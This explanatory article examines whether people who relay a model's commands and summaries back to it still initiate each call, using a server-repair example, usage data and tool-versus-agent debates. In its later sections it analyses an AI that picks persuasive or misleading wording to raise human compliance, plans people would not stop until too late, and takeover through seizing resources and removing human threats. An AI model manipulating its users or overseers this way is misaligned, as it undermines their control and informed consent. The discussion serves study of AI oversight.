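# Model-written prompts and instructions that users feed back into AI systems

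## What people do when they feed a model's instructions back to it

People sometimes relay the output of a large language model, which here means passing the model's text, or the results of following it, back into the same or another AI system with little or no change. For example, one person asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude to draft a good prompt, then pastes the draft into a new chat. Another runs a command that a chatbot proposed, then pastes the output back to get the next command. A model-written prompt is text that a model wrote to be used as the input for a later request.

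People who feed a model's instructions back to it may not have chosen the words or the next step, and sometimes not even the goal. This matters because the human message carries so much weight in arguments about who controls AI. An ordinary chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it, so a person can seem to begin everything it does, but that is harder to claim when the person is relaying the model's own instructions.

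### How a chat works

A call is one request to a model, and it produces one response. The computation then ends, and nothing in the conversation runs until the next call. A chat feels continuous because the app sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model works from the whole conversation every time.

The same arrangement appears in the provider's records. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million requests from its API, the connection through which other programs use the model. Nothing linked each request to earlier exchanges, so *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) could analyse them only as single pairs of prompt and response.

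A session is one conversation, in which the model can use the earlier messages. A new session starts without them, so by default the model has only its training, the provider's standing instructions and whatever the user types or pastes. Some products add a memory feature that carries notes from one session to the next (Claude's chat app gained one in the second half of 2025).

In a plain chat window, the model doesn't run again until someone sends a message. Each time, the person can read the response, ask for something else or close the window. This is why people tend to treat each human message as a point of control.

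An agent can make many model calls for each user message. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the software around the model runs the commands the model chooses and sends back the results without waiting for anyone. A person who runs commands suggested in a chat window and pastes back the output does the same job by hand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

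### Four ways of relaying

People ask a model to write a prompt or a summary of where things stand, then paste it into a new session as the opening message. They do this because chats have a maximum length and long ones tend to get slow and muddled. Programmers use the word "handoff" when a job passes from one agent or session to another, as in the title of Robitza's (2026) blog post, *Agent Handoffs and the Human Bottleneck*.

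People also follow plans that models write for them. The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorted conversations by what they produced and found that the most common personal plans included travel itineraries and workout schedules. Using a workout schedule becomes relaying once the user does Monday's exercises, reports that the squats went badly, and asks what to do on Wednesday. The user is reporting the result of following the model's text, and the model's next reply depends on that report.

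Programmers do this in a shorter loop with commands and code. They run what the model wrote and, when something breaks, give it the error. In a study of AI's impact on software development, Anthropic (2025) used this as its example of how little a person may contribute: the input may be "simply pasting error messages back to Claude".

The last practice is carrying text between two AI systems. The closest documented case has a model on only one side. In the blog post *Meat-based LLM proxies* (2026), Frank Allenby described colleagues and friends who give a model whatever he tells them and send him its reply. Allenby writes his own messages, but if he did the same, he and the other person would be carrying text between two models.

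### A website goes down

In an ordinary repair, the parts of "starting" something can happen separately. For example, a woman who knows little about servers might run a small online shop on a rented one. One morning the site shows only "502 Bad Gateway", so she describes this to a chatbot and asks for help getting the site back.

The model suggests `systemctl status nginx`, which shows whether the web server program is running. She runs it and pastes the output. The program is running, so the model suggests checking its error log, which shows that it cannot reach the shop software behind it. Two more commands show that the shop software crashed because the disk ran out of space. Three more trace the problem to a single log file that takes up 29 gigabytes of a 40-gigabyte disk. The eighth command permanently erases that file's contents, the ninth restarts the shop software, and the tenth confirms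 that the site is working again.

She could stop here, but the model's reply also raises the possibility that the disk will fill up again. She runs two more commands, which show that there is plenty of room for now and that nothing on the server trims the log. The chat is now long, and the model offers to write a summary for a new one. She types "yes please". The page-long summary describes the server, records the repair, and lists two remaining jobs, neither of which she had asked for: setting up automatic log trimming and moving the customer database to its own disk. She pastes the summary into a new session and sends it.

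| Her messages | What she sent | Goal | Words | Next step | Decision to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the fault and a request for help | Hers | Hers | Left to the model | Hers |
| 2–8 | The output of seven diagnostic commands | Hers | The server's, printed by commands the model wrote | The model's | Hers |
| 9–11 | "Done", twice, then output showing that the site works | Hers | Hers (one word), then the server's | The model's | Hers |
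| 12–13 | The output of two commands about a recurrence | The model's, and she went along | The server's | The model's | Hers |
| 14 | "Yes please" | The model's, and she agreed | Hers | The model's | Hers |
| 15 | The summary, in a new session | Mostly the model's: two new jobs | The model's | The model's | Hers |

The last column never changes, but the others switch from one party to the other at different points. The next step switches with the first reply, the goal around the twelfth message, and the words not fully until the fifteenth. For most of the repair, the words come from the server rather than from her or the model, although the model's choice of command determines which facts about the server she sees and reports.

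At message 15, the page appears in the new session as a user message, as if the user had typed it herself. Unless the text includes a note about its origin, nothing shows that a model wrote it, so the two new jobs look like things she wants.

In the Claude Code study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and assign each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, which include the choice of commands. The shop owner's first eleven messages are a more lopsided version of that pattern, since she set the aim and left the method to the model. Her last four are less typical because by then the model was doing the planning too.

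Anthropic's model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, and an expert's message set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Her inexperience therefore doesn't explain all of this. When the model chooses a long run of steps, the user may have lost track of the work or may know exactly what to delegate.

### How common it is

Counts of relaying as such are hard to come by. The closest thing is a category in the Economic Index called the "feedback loop".

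Claude sorts the index's conversations into five types. Three (learning, task iteration and validation) count as "augmentation", and two (directive and feedback loop) count as "automation". In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. *Economic primitives* defines a feedback loop as a conversation in which "users automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed". The 2025 software study's wording, "task completion guided by environmental feedback", fits the website better, and its example is a user who sends errors back.

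That study covered 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025. Anthropic classed 35.8 percent of those on Claude Code as feedback loops, compared with 21.3 percent on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product. An appendix compares coding with all other uses of Claude.ai and reports that feedback loops were 18.3 percent higher for coding. If those are percentage points, as the other figures suggest, only about 3 percent of conversations on other subjects were feedback loops. In early 2025, the people who relayed messages as in the website example were mostly programmers.

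The latest overall share that can be calculated is from November 2025, when Anthropic classed 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations as automation and 32 percent as directive, which leaves about 13 percent for feedback loops. The main texts of the March and June 2026 editions give no separate share for feedback loops, though the March edition, *Learning curves*, reports a slight rise in augmentation on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2026). The June edition is the latest according to the index's own page, last updated on June 26, 2026. A fragment of country data from February 2026, in a copy of the index's dataset titled *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, puts the share at 9.3 percent for the United Arab Emirates, but this is based on 438 conversations and is weak evidence of the overall share. The drop from 21.3 to 13 percent isn't a trend, because the first figure covers only coding.

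The 13 percent covers several kinds of behavior. The June edition illustrates the category with a user who has an email edited and then asks for it to be "more casual", which is a new request. The category also includes the shop owner who pastes her seventh block of output without wanting anything new, people who study every line before running it, and people who study none. The 2025 study describes the feedback loop as involving human validation and supervision, but a transcript can't show what someone did before pasting.

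The classifier also misses some relaying, because the chat data treat each conversation as a unit and it can't follow text from one session into the next. It would quite likely label the shop owner's fifteenth message as directive, meaning a user handing Claude a well-specified task, even though that message is the purest example of relaying in the story. A reply carried over from a different company's chatbot would be just as hard to spot. The true share of relaying could therefore be higher or lower than 13 percent, which is only a rough estimate of the size of one of the places where relaying happens.

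Programmers, at least, will probably stop copying command output by hand, because agents do it themselves. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that more capable systems would likely need less and less input from users. In its June 2026 edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human message. When users send fewer messages, each one has more effect on the result, so it matters more who wrote it.

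### "Meat proxy"

In August 2026 the programmer Niklas Gruhn described a practice closely related to relaying. In a blog post, he complained about colleagues who answer a question on Slack, or a comment on their code, with a long block of text from Claude, and he called such a person a meat proxy. Willison (2026), in *Don't be a meat proxy*, repeated the term approvingly, then added that Allenby had used it in March. A dictionary-style entry on the Kottke blog, *Meat proxy*, soon defined it as someone who forwards AI output without reading, understanding or validating it, and who "acts only as a relay between the AI system and the intended recipient".

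*Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, by Carrigan, quotes Gruhn's objection at length. Gruhn is mostly concerned about wasted effort. He can ask Claude himself, which is faster and lets him control what it sees. He says its output takes work to read because it is wordy and often plausible nonsense, and the person passing it on has added nothing to make up for that. He wants people to read the output, check it and then write the answer in their own words, which is decent evidence that they did the first two. Carrigan, who admits to posting model output on his own blog at times, said the name "meat proxy" might be enough to make him stop.

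Allenby found that he could not argue with someone who relayed a model's replies, because that person was not doing the reasoning. The person passed whatever Allenby said to a model, which wrote a new defence of the person's position, though nobody in the exchange had thought that position through.

Both men are writing about text sent to another person, and their advice doesn't fully apply to text that goes back into a model. The shop owner would do harm by rewording the server's error log, because the model needs the exact text. Pasting it also wastes no other person's time. Allenby's point applies better than Gruhn's because it concerns whether the human in the middle does any of the thinking, which matters whether the shop owner's message goes to a person or a model.

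### Pressing send and other senses of "initiating"

She pressed send fifteen times, so she initiated every call in the sense of triggering it. To initiate something can also mean to want it first. She wanted the site back, but she didn't want a second disk until she saw one suggested on the page. It can mean to decide what happens next, which she gave up with her opening message, or to find the words for a request. It can also mean to have the power to call the thing off, which she had throughout, whether or not she thought of using it.

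An independent initiator is a person who starts a call for reasons of their own and could have asked for something else or stopped. The shop owner qualifies at message 1. Whether she still qualifies at message 15 depends on how strict the test is. She had a reason, since she wanted her shop to stay up, and she could have typed something different. People who think that is enough will be comfortable with Holden Karnofsky's 2012 definition of a "tool" AI, which shows its user an answer and leaves the user to act on it. Those who require more may prefer to divide agency into parts that different parties can hold at once. Stricter views treat her fifteen keystrokes as little more than part of the connection to the server.

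When a person relays a model's instructions back to it, does that person still independently start the next call, or has the model's earlier output in effect started it through them?

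## The view that the person still starts every call

The simplest answer is that the shop owner starts each call. If she had shut her laptop, the summary would have stayed in the old chat window. People who hold this view can grant that the model chose the words, the next step and even the two new jobs, because they treat choosing as separate from starting and say that only she did the starting. They consider her as much an independent initiator at message 15 as at message 1.

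### A tool that shows its plan

The best-known version of the idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. Both work out which action would best serve a goal. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to a person.

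Karnofsky's example, which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can print the route or send it to a phone, or change some settings and look at another if they dislike it. In Karnofsky's words, the route is there "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish".

He also sketched the idea as a short program, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute quoted in a 2012 response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, picks the highest-scoring action and ends with the line `report($leading_action)`. Changing "report" to "execute" would make the program an agent. Yudkowsky called the reporting kind a planning oracle, meaning a system that outputs plans for others to carry out.

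Turn-by-turn navigation is a close everyday match for relaying. The phone displays an instruction, the driver follows it, and the phone uses her new position to work out the next one. She may follow forty in a row without thinking about any of them, and nobody would say that the phone drove to Leeds. But Google Maps doesn't propose a different destination, and the shop owner's chatbot did something like that when it added a second disk to the list. The comparison therefore fits the shop owner's first eleven messages much better than her fifteenth.

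Karnofsky also trusted Google Maps because it doesn't try to maximise any single quantity, so he saw no reason it would trick him. That depends on how engineers build the system and may not hold for a chatbot. But his point about discarding the route applies readily to chatbots too, because it depends only on the user's position.

### What she keeps when she pastes word for word

Yudkowsky thought that anyone choosing such a design should understand exactly what the design achieves by routing plans through a human. He admitted he hadn't got far in stating this precisely himself. Some of what it achieves is easy to list, at least in the shop owner's case.

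Before running the eighth command, which emptied the log file, she could have asked the model for a version that kept the last thousand lines, in case they showed why the file had grown. She could have sent the command to a friend who runs servers, or asked another chatbot what it did. She could also have waited, which would have left the site down but the log file intact. Even after pasting the command unchanged, she had all of these options until she pressed enter.

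She also had a written record. Coding agents keep logs too, but her text existed before each step, and no step began until she sent it. The summary was in ordinary English, and she could have deleted either of the new jobs from it before pressing send.

In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes asking Claude to build a search tool for his own writing, a job he had put off for years. In under an hour, Claude scraped his website, downloaded the software it needed, set up the search system and made an interface for it, while Clark worked on the essay and checked in occasionally. He started the job, but the agent's software started most of the calls in it. If the shop owner had put a similar agent on her server and turned off its requests for approval, her first message could have set off all the commands that fixed the site.

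Most software works more like Clark's agent than like a chat window. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without the user's approval. The pause in a chat is therefore a design choice, and companies can remove it when it becomes a nuisance.

Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, gave a reason to keep a person starting every call, at least for very capable systems. He proposed a rule that such a system may only put pixels on a screen. Outside auditors would have some chance of checking whether a company obeyed that rule, whereas a limit on how much an agent may do would be blurry and hard to enforce. Byrnes assumed that the system's answers would be honest and not manipulative, and he added a note in 2022 saying that the post no longer reflected his thinking. His narrower point about checking still holds, because an auditor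 can tell whether a program has access to a server far more easily than whether a person has thought about a command.

### Suggested prompts and live prompts

Interface researchers have written the same idea into their theory. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps how people combine typed prompts with clicks, highlights and sliders to instruct a model. The map has six elements: the person, the text prompt, the interaction (such as a click), the combined instruction, the model and the artifact (the image, text or code the person is working on). Arrows show which element can feed into which.

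They deliberately left out any arrow from the model to the text prompt. A model can display a suggested prompt, but the suggestion takes effect only after "explicit user or UI [user interface] mediation". Otherwise, they write, "AI can prompt itself without human control".

The scheme handled all 66 systems they tested it on, including several in which the model suggests prompts and the user picks one. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they had filtered those systems from 483 candidates and kept only ones that offered some kind of user action besides typing. The missing arrow is also a rule they adopted, based on design guidelines that call for users to have full control. Designers can use it to decide what to protect, but it doesn't establish how much control a person has when she clicks on a suggestion. The words "or UI" are a bit worrying too, since an interface might forward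 the suggestion by itself, although elsewhere the paper requires an explicit step from the user.

The shop owner's summary doesn't fit the scheme neatly. A text prompt is defined as something a person wrote or edited by hand, and she did neither. Earlier conversation counts as an artifact, and artifacts "are not instructions". But she sent the summary with nothing else, so the new session had no other instruction to work from.

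### Advice and acts

In *From Recommender to Actor*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Rashid (2026) asks when a model's output stops being information and becomes an executable intervention in the world. Rashid uses four criteria: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, an informal essay about the paper, rephrases them as questions: whether the system can change anything outside itself, whether it chooses the means, whether the results would be hard to undo, and whether they matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust. If the answers are yes, Rashid says, the system has "delegated executable authority" and is no longer a simple assistant.

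The eighth command meets, or nearly meets, three of the four criteria. The model chose the means, nobody can recover the file's contents, and the server matters to the shop owner and her customers. But a chatbot in a browser window can't change anything on the server, so the command fails the criterion about changing things. By this test, the model gave her advice and she erased the file's contents herself. An agent with access to the server could have run the same command for the same reason and met all four criteria.

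That supports the view, and Rashid does treat the older arrangement, in which "a person still had to press the button", as different in kind. But Rashid values the button for the pause before it, when people hesitate and ask whether they should act at all. Rashid mainly fears that people will become passive. If the shop owner copies a command and runs it within four seconds, she has had that pause but hasn't used it.

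### The syringe and the whisky

Criminal lawyers have long argued about a similar problem, in which one person supplies the means or encouragement and another commits the crime. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, and say it breaks the chain of causation.

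The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2007. According to *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand law blog, Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because Bosque knew what he was doing and chose to inject himself. They also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a user's arm during the injection.

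In their reasoning, they quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who argued that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

This is probably the view's best argument. The model gave the shop owner a complete command, and she ran it. If handing over a full syringe doesn't make the supplier the cause of the injection, it's hard to see how displaying a command in a chat window could make the model the cause of the erasure.

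Hart and Honoré's rule excludes people who act in concert, but the shop owner and the chatbot did not necessarily do so just because they were working on the same repair. Kennedy and Bosque also cooperated, and the Lords still found no meaningful legal sense in which they had acted in concert.

The Lords listed exceptions to the rule for the young, the vulnerable and people who aren't fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Lawyers call a person an innocent agent if someone else uses them to commit a crime without their knowledge. The standard example is a nurse who gives a patient an injection without knowing that a murderer has swapped the medicine for poison. The law treats the murderer, not the nurse, as the killer.

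In 2026, the English courts had to decide how much a person needs to know. Benjamin Field had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and had secretly drugged him over several months. Farquhar died in 2015 after taking whisky and a sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Field's hidden wish for Farquhar's death had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing when he drank. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has promised to help him but secretly means to let him drown.

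The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) rejected that reasoning and quashed the conviction. The judges found no evidence that Farquhar's decision to drink had depended on what he thought Field would do if he got into trouble. They added that the case would be different if Field had slipped Farquhar the sedative, because the drug would have made the whisky more dangerous than Farquhar knew. In December, the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. The court held that a supplier's secret intention to kill doesn't by itself make the other person's decision uninformed. Field now faces a retrial.

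So the person drinking needs to know what is in the glass, but not necessarily what the person pouring hopes for. In the website case, even if the model had a hidden aim, that alone wouldn't stop the act from being the shop owner's, though a false description of the command could. If the model's reply had said that the eighth command compresses the log, she would have erased the file without knowing it, much as the nurse gives the poison. If the reply explained that the contents would be gone for good, and she understood that, then she erased them knowingly.

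More likely, her case is somewhere in between, and she may have only half followed the explanation. Nobody deceived her, and it isn't obvious that she made a mistake, because a person who runs a command she knows she doesn't understand has no false belief about it. She has taken a risk, and the courts' formula doesn't settle how "informed" that is.

The formula gives an odd result for message 15. The model had contributed more to that message than to any other, but the message was the easiest to understand because it was in plain English and listed two jobs. If she read it, sending it was one of her better-informed decisions.

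The comparison with criminal law has limits. Criminal courts decide whom to punish, and a chatbot can't be tried. The Lords also warned in *Kennedy* that "causation is not a single, unvarying concept". Even when the second person's act breaks the chain of causation, the law can still hold the first person liable as an accomplice. Williams wrote, "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help." Kennedy escaped liability as an accomplice only because Bosque's act was not a crime. A supporter of the view can therefore say that the shop owner started every call and still accept that the model heavily influenced most of them.

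### A veto that nobody uses

The shop owner followed all fourteen of the model's suggestions, so an opponent will say that her power to stop mattered very little. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post made much the same complaint, that humans can technically stay in the loop without making much difference. European data-protection guidance makes a similar point about officials who rubber-stamp a computer's decision.

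Her record is weaker evidence than it looks. If she refused one suggestion in ten at random, she would still have about a 23 percent chance of accepting fourteen in a row (0.9 to the fourteenth power). Real refusals aren't random, which makes her record even harder to interpret. The suggestions were working, so a careful person would have had little reason to refuse them. The Lords likewise asked whether Bosque had a choice, not how often he had turned down heroin.

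Her power to stop also limited what could happen, even though she didn't use it. The repair could go no faster than she could paste, and if she had fallen asleep after the seventh command, the eighth would have waited until morning. That would have left time for her to change her mind, or for a friend to call and tell her not to erase anything yet. If the model had suggested wiping the whole disk, in words she could understand, she would probably have stopped. The repair could continue only through steps she was willing to take, even if the model had no information about when she would stop.

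The person can refuse only what she recognises as a problem, which weakens this reply. Yudkowsky gave the example of a planning oracle that outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The people reading the answer can't check how the protein will fold, so they are free to refuse the plan but have no good way of telling when they should. A novice is in a similar position with many server commands, and people who read less before approving will catch fewer problems.

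The limit on speed still holds, because it doesn't require her to read anything, but the limit on content depends on what would make her stop. At message 15, she would have vetoed anything that alarmed her, but moving a database to its own disk sounds like sensible maintenance.

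## The view that the person has become the system's output channel

The shop owner's power to refuse protects her less if the system can predict what she will refuse. It can then propose only steps she will accept, so her consent becomes part of carrying out its plan. People who take this view say she has become the system's output channel, meaning whatever carries its choices into the world. A robot's motors are an output channel, as are a trading program's connection to the exchange and a user who runs every command a chatbot writes.

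People who hold this view accept that the user pressed send fifteen times, but they don't take this as evidence that she made the decisions. They compare her to a robot's motor, which has to turn before the robot can move but doesn't decide where the robot goes.

### Two ways to score a plan

Yudkowsky gave the idea a fairly exact form. An ordinary agent, according to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Advanced nonagent*, observes the world, builds a model of it, forecasts what various actions would lead to, chooses the one with the best forecast and carries it out. A planning oracle differs at the choosing step. It scores each plan on the assumption that people will follow it:

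E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan]

Here π₀ is the plan, and do(π₀) means that the system outputs it. U, for utility, measures how good the result is by the designers' chosen standard, such as lives saved. E is the expected value, the average of U over all possible outcomes, with more likely ones counting more. The vertical bar means "given that", and HumansObeyPlan is the assumption that people who read the plan carry it out. The whole expression is how well things would go on average if the system issued this plan and people followed it.

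Without the assumption, the formula is the one an ordinary agent uses:

E[U | do(π₀)]

This is how well things would go on average if the system issued the plan, whatever people then did with it. The forecast now has to include how people react, so getting them to obey the plan becomes part of the system's task.

Suppose plan A is worth 100 if people follow it, plan B is worth 60 if they follow it, and a plan they ignore is worth 0. The chance that people will follow the plan is 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. The planning oracle compares 100 with 60 and outputs A. The agent scores A at 0.3 × 100 = 30 and B at 0.9 × 60 = 54, so it outputs B.

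So far the agent looks like the better adviser. Its users average 54, while the planning oracle's users average 30 because most of them ignore the plan. Similarly, a sensible doctor prefers a treatment the patient will stick with over a better one the patient will abandon.

The difficulty comes with wording. Suppose a more persuasive description of A would raise the chance of people following it to 0.6, with no change to the plan itself.

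| Plan | Value if people follow it | Chance that they do | Planning oracle's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain wording | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| A, persuasive wording | 100 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |

The agent now outputs the persuasive version of A, and any wording that raised the chance above 0.54 would have been enough. The planning oracle gives both wordings the same score. It could still output a misleading one by accident, since its formula doesn't reward clarity either, but doing so wouldn't raise its score.

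Neither formula specifies how the wording persuades people. It may explain the benefits better, or it may leave out a drawback that would have put them off. If U measures exactly what the readers want, they end up better off anyway, which is roughly how people defend white lies, but if U is slightly wrong, the same wording persuades them to do something they would have been right to refuse.

In the website case, plan A might be to copy the huge log elsewhere before emptying it, which keeps the evidence but takes six commands. Plan B might be to empty the log at once with a single command, which a tired novice is much more likely to finish. The planning oracle would give her plan A and the agent would give her plan B, but she couldn't tell from either reply which kind of system she was using.

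### Text as a means of acting

A common proposal for making a powerful AI safe is to let it produce only text and treat the text as suggestions. Yudkowsky argues that if nothing else about the design changes, the system is still an agent and "its text output is its motor channel". It selects the text with the highest expected value, as a robot of the same design would select a movement, and its readers are part of the environment it is optimizing. The humans may interrupt the loop between planning and acting outside the system, but the system's own calculation stays the same.

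An auditor could confirm that a company obeys Byrnes's pixels-only rule without knowing which formula the system uses, so most of the safety comes from Byrnes's assumption that the answers are honest.

Yudkowsky's claim about what a text-only limit fails to change is conditional. It applies to a system that scores its replies by their effect on the reader, and whether any actual chatbot does this depends on how its developers trained it. The agent must also predict its readers' reactions reasonably well. If it badly misjudged the shop owner, it might choose wording that made her close the laptop.

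People on the forum LessWrong had worked out some of the consequences in 2012, while arguing about Karnofsky's tools. One commenter observed that the effects of producing a plan depend mainly on how its readers react. This could favour attractive but misleading plans. It could also make plans more reasonable, because a proposal to kill everyone achieves nothing if the operators refuse it.

Another participant was more pessimistic. A plan would score badly if people would abandon it once its early steps alarmed them, so the high scores would go to plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Most plans would also go better with the system's continued help, so people following high-scoring plans would tend to come back for more advice.

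That last point nearly describes relaying. The summary led the shop owner to return with two more jobs, and she pasted it into a new session. This is poor evidence about how the model chose its text, because a conscientious human technician might have left her the same list.

One objector in the 2012 debate replied that a tool only has to report correctly which plans score highest, and that its calculation needn't include what happens after the report. This fairly describes a planning oracle. The more pessimistic argument applies only to a system whose score includes the readers' reaction.

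### When the danger is in the plan

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) gave a different reason for thinking that the human step matters little. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he focused on systems that can do original science and on extremely ambitious goals, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software at high speed).

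In Bensinger's thought experiment, someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with the odds weighted by length. The person knows only that the plan would succeed in producing fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger argues that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

The reasoning is that a project this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. For almost any goal, the project is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and eliminating possible threats. Human bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also a threat, because they could build a rival AI. None of this requires the system to hate anyone or to have a body. Bensinger adds in a footnote that text outputs count as actions.

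If that is right, it makes little difference who carries out the plan. A committee following a printout would get the same result as a robot, so routing a plan through people doesn't make it safe.

But this doesn't show that the people are only a channel. Whoever presses Bensinger's button starts the catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and the argument still works if they press it freely and for their own reasons. It also assumes that a single press carries out the whole plan. The shop owner had fifteen steps to carry out, and between most of them she saw what the last one had done. If a person abandons a plan halfway through, the outcome may be quite different from the one that made the plan dangerous.

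The argument also assumes that AI systems will produce plans that resemble the random draw. Bensinger thought machine learning was heading that way because it builds powerful search processes without reproducing the machinery of a human mind, and expected the same problem from systems trained to imitate people, if they ever became capable enough. Bensinger conceded in a footnote that random plans are not a particularly good approximation of real systems.

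In the comments, Quintin Pope objected that one can describe any process for generating plans as random sampling, so the conclusion depends on which plans the process makes likely and how those differ from the plans people tend to think of. Pope added that training on human data makes networks generalise in somewhat human ways. Another commenter asked why any difference wasn't enough, and a third put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to be fine. Pope expected a full review to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for the idea that artificial and biological networks learn alike.

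Pope's argument is stronger for plans like the one the shop owner followed. A human administrator might well have typed the shop owner's twelve commands, which are common in manuals and forum posts. Bensinger's argument has little bearing on a broken website, which he didn't intend it to address. His worry is harder to dismiss when a plan is for something nobody has ever done, because such a plan has fewer human examples behind it.

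### The man who placed AlphaGo's stones

In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol played a match in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, sitting across from Lee with a monitor beside him that displayed the program's moves. Huang's job was to put AlphaGo's stones on the board, since the program could not do so itself.

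A photograph in Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) shows Aja Huang and Lee Sedol at the table, and the headline names the computer as the winner. Huang placed all of AlphaGo's stones and could have put any of them somewhere else or walked out, yet nobody thinks that he beat Lee. He also understood the game, having written his own Go program, Erica, which won at the 2010 Computer Olympiad.

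So a person can know the subject well and have the power to stop without the choices becoming his. This is a problem for anyone who bases the shop owner's independence solely on her power to stop.

Huang's case also shows that a system can turn a person into a channel without manipulating them. AlphaGo could choose its moves on the assumption that the stones would go where the monitor showed, because Huang put them there. In the earlier example, if people were certain to follow either plan, the agent would score A at 100 and B at 60, as the planning oracle does, and persuasive wording would add nothing. The choice between the two formulas matters less when a person relays the system's output more reliably.

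### The echoborg experiments

*A truly human interface* (2015), by the London School of Economics social psychologists Corti and Gillespie, studied people who relay a machine's speech. Trained graduate students repeated words almost as soon as they heard them through a hidden earpiece. Stanley Milgram, best known for his experiments on obedience, had used the technique in the late 1970s to have one person speak another's words. He once supplied the answers for 11- and 12-year-olds while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed.

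Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden speaker with a chatbot and called the combination an echoborg. A researcher in another room entered the participant's words into the chatbot, then read its reply into a microphone for the student to repeat.

The first study was a Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to work out which of two conversation partners is human. Each of 41 interrogators typed messages for ten minutes to a person and to a chatbot called Cleverbot. For 21 interrogators, the replies appeared as text, and all of them identified the human. For the other 20, two students spoke the replies aloud, and 18 identified the human, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the average rating of how human the chatbot seemed was about 4 out of 10 when its replies were spoken, compared with 2.1 when they appeared as text, even though the interrogators knew that the students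 spoke only the words sent to them.

In the second study, the researchers told 58 people that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or making up words in imitation of one. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot, apart from a few stock answers about things like its name. Of the 30 people who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought their partner was imitating a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat facing a student.

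The third study used three chatbots and 41 people who expected an ordinary conversation with a stranger. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the chatbot's replies as text said they felt they had spoken to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met an echoborg. However, 15 of those 20 suspected the echoborg of acting or following a script, and the echoborg group was less comfortable on average than the text group.

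Corti and Gillespie (2016) looked at how often people tried to clear up misunderstandings with Cleverbot. They did so less often when its words appeared on a screen or when they knew a program had produced them. Allenby's complaint about arguing with a colleague who relays a model's replies fits these findings, since he had put in the effort people make for another person.

All of these experiments measure what listeners do or believe, and in the second study most of the people who faced a student were wrong about who had chosen the words. This is some reason to doubt the feeling that the shop owner obviously starts every call, because she is the only person in view and observers seem quick to credit whoever they can see. But the experiments didn't ask who had started the exchange, and the students were speaking to another person, whereas the shop owner's messages go to a model.

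### Agreeing to relay

The main reply to both comparisons is that Huang and the students had agreed to pass things on faithfully. Huang would have failed at his job and spoiled the match if he had put a stone where he liked, and a student would have ruined the trial if she had added a remark of her own. An ordinary user has made no such agreement, except perhaps in some cases where an AI persona directs the user, so nobody has grounds to complain when the shop owner deletes a job from the summary.

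The reply explains a good deal. People don't credit Huang with the moves partly because he had decided before the game, for his own reasons, not to choose them. The shop owner kept the right to choose her commands, even if she seldom used it.

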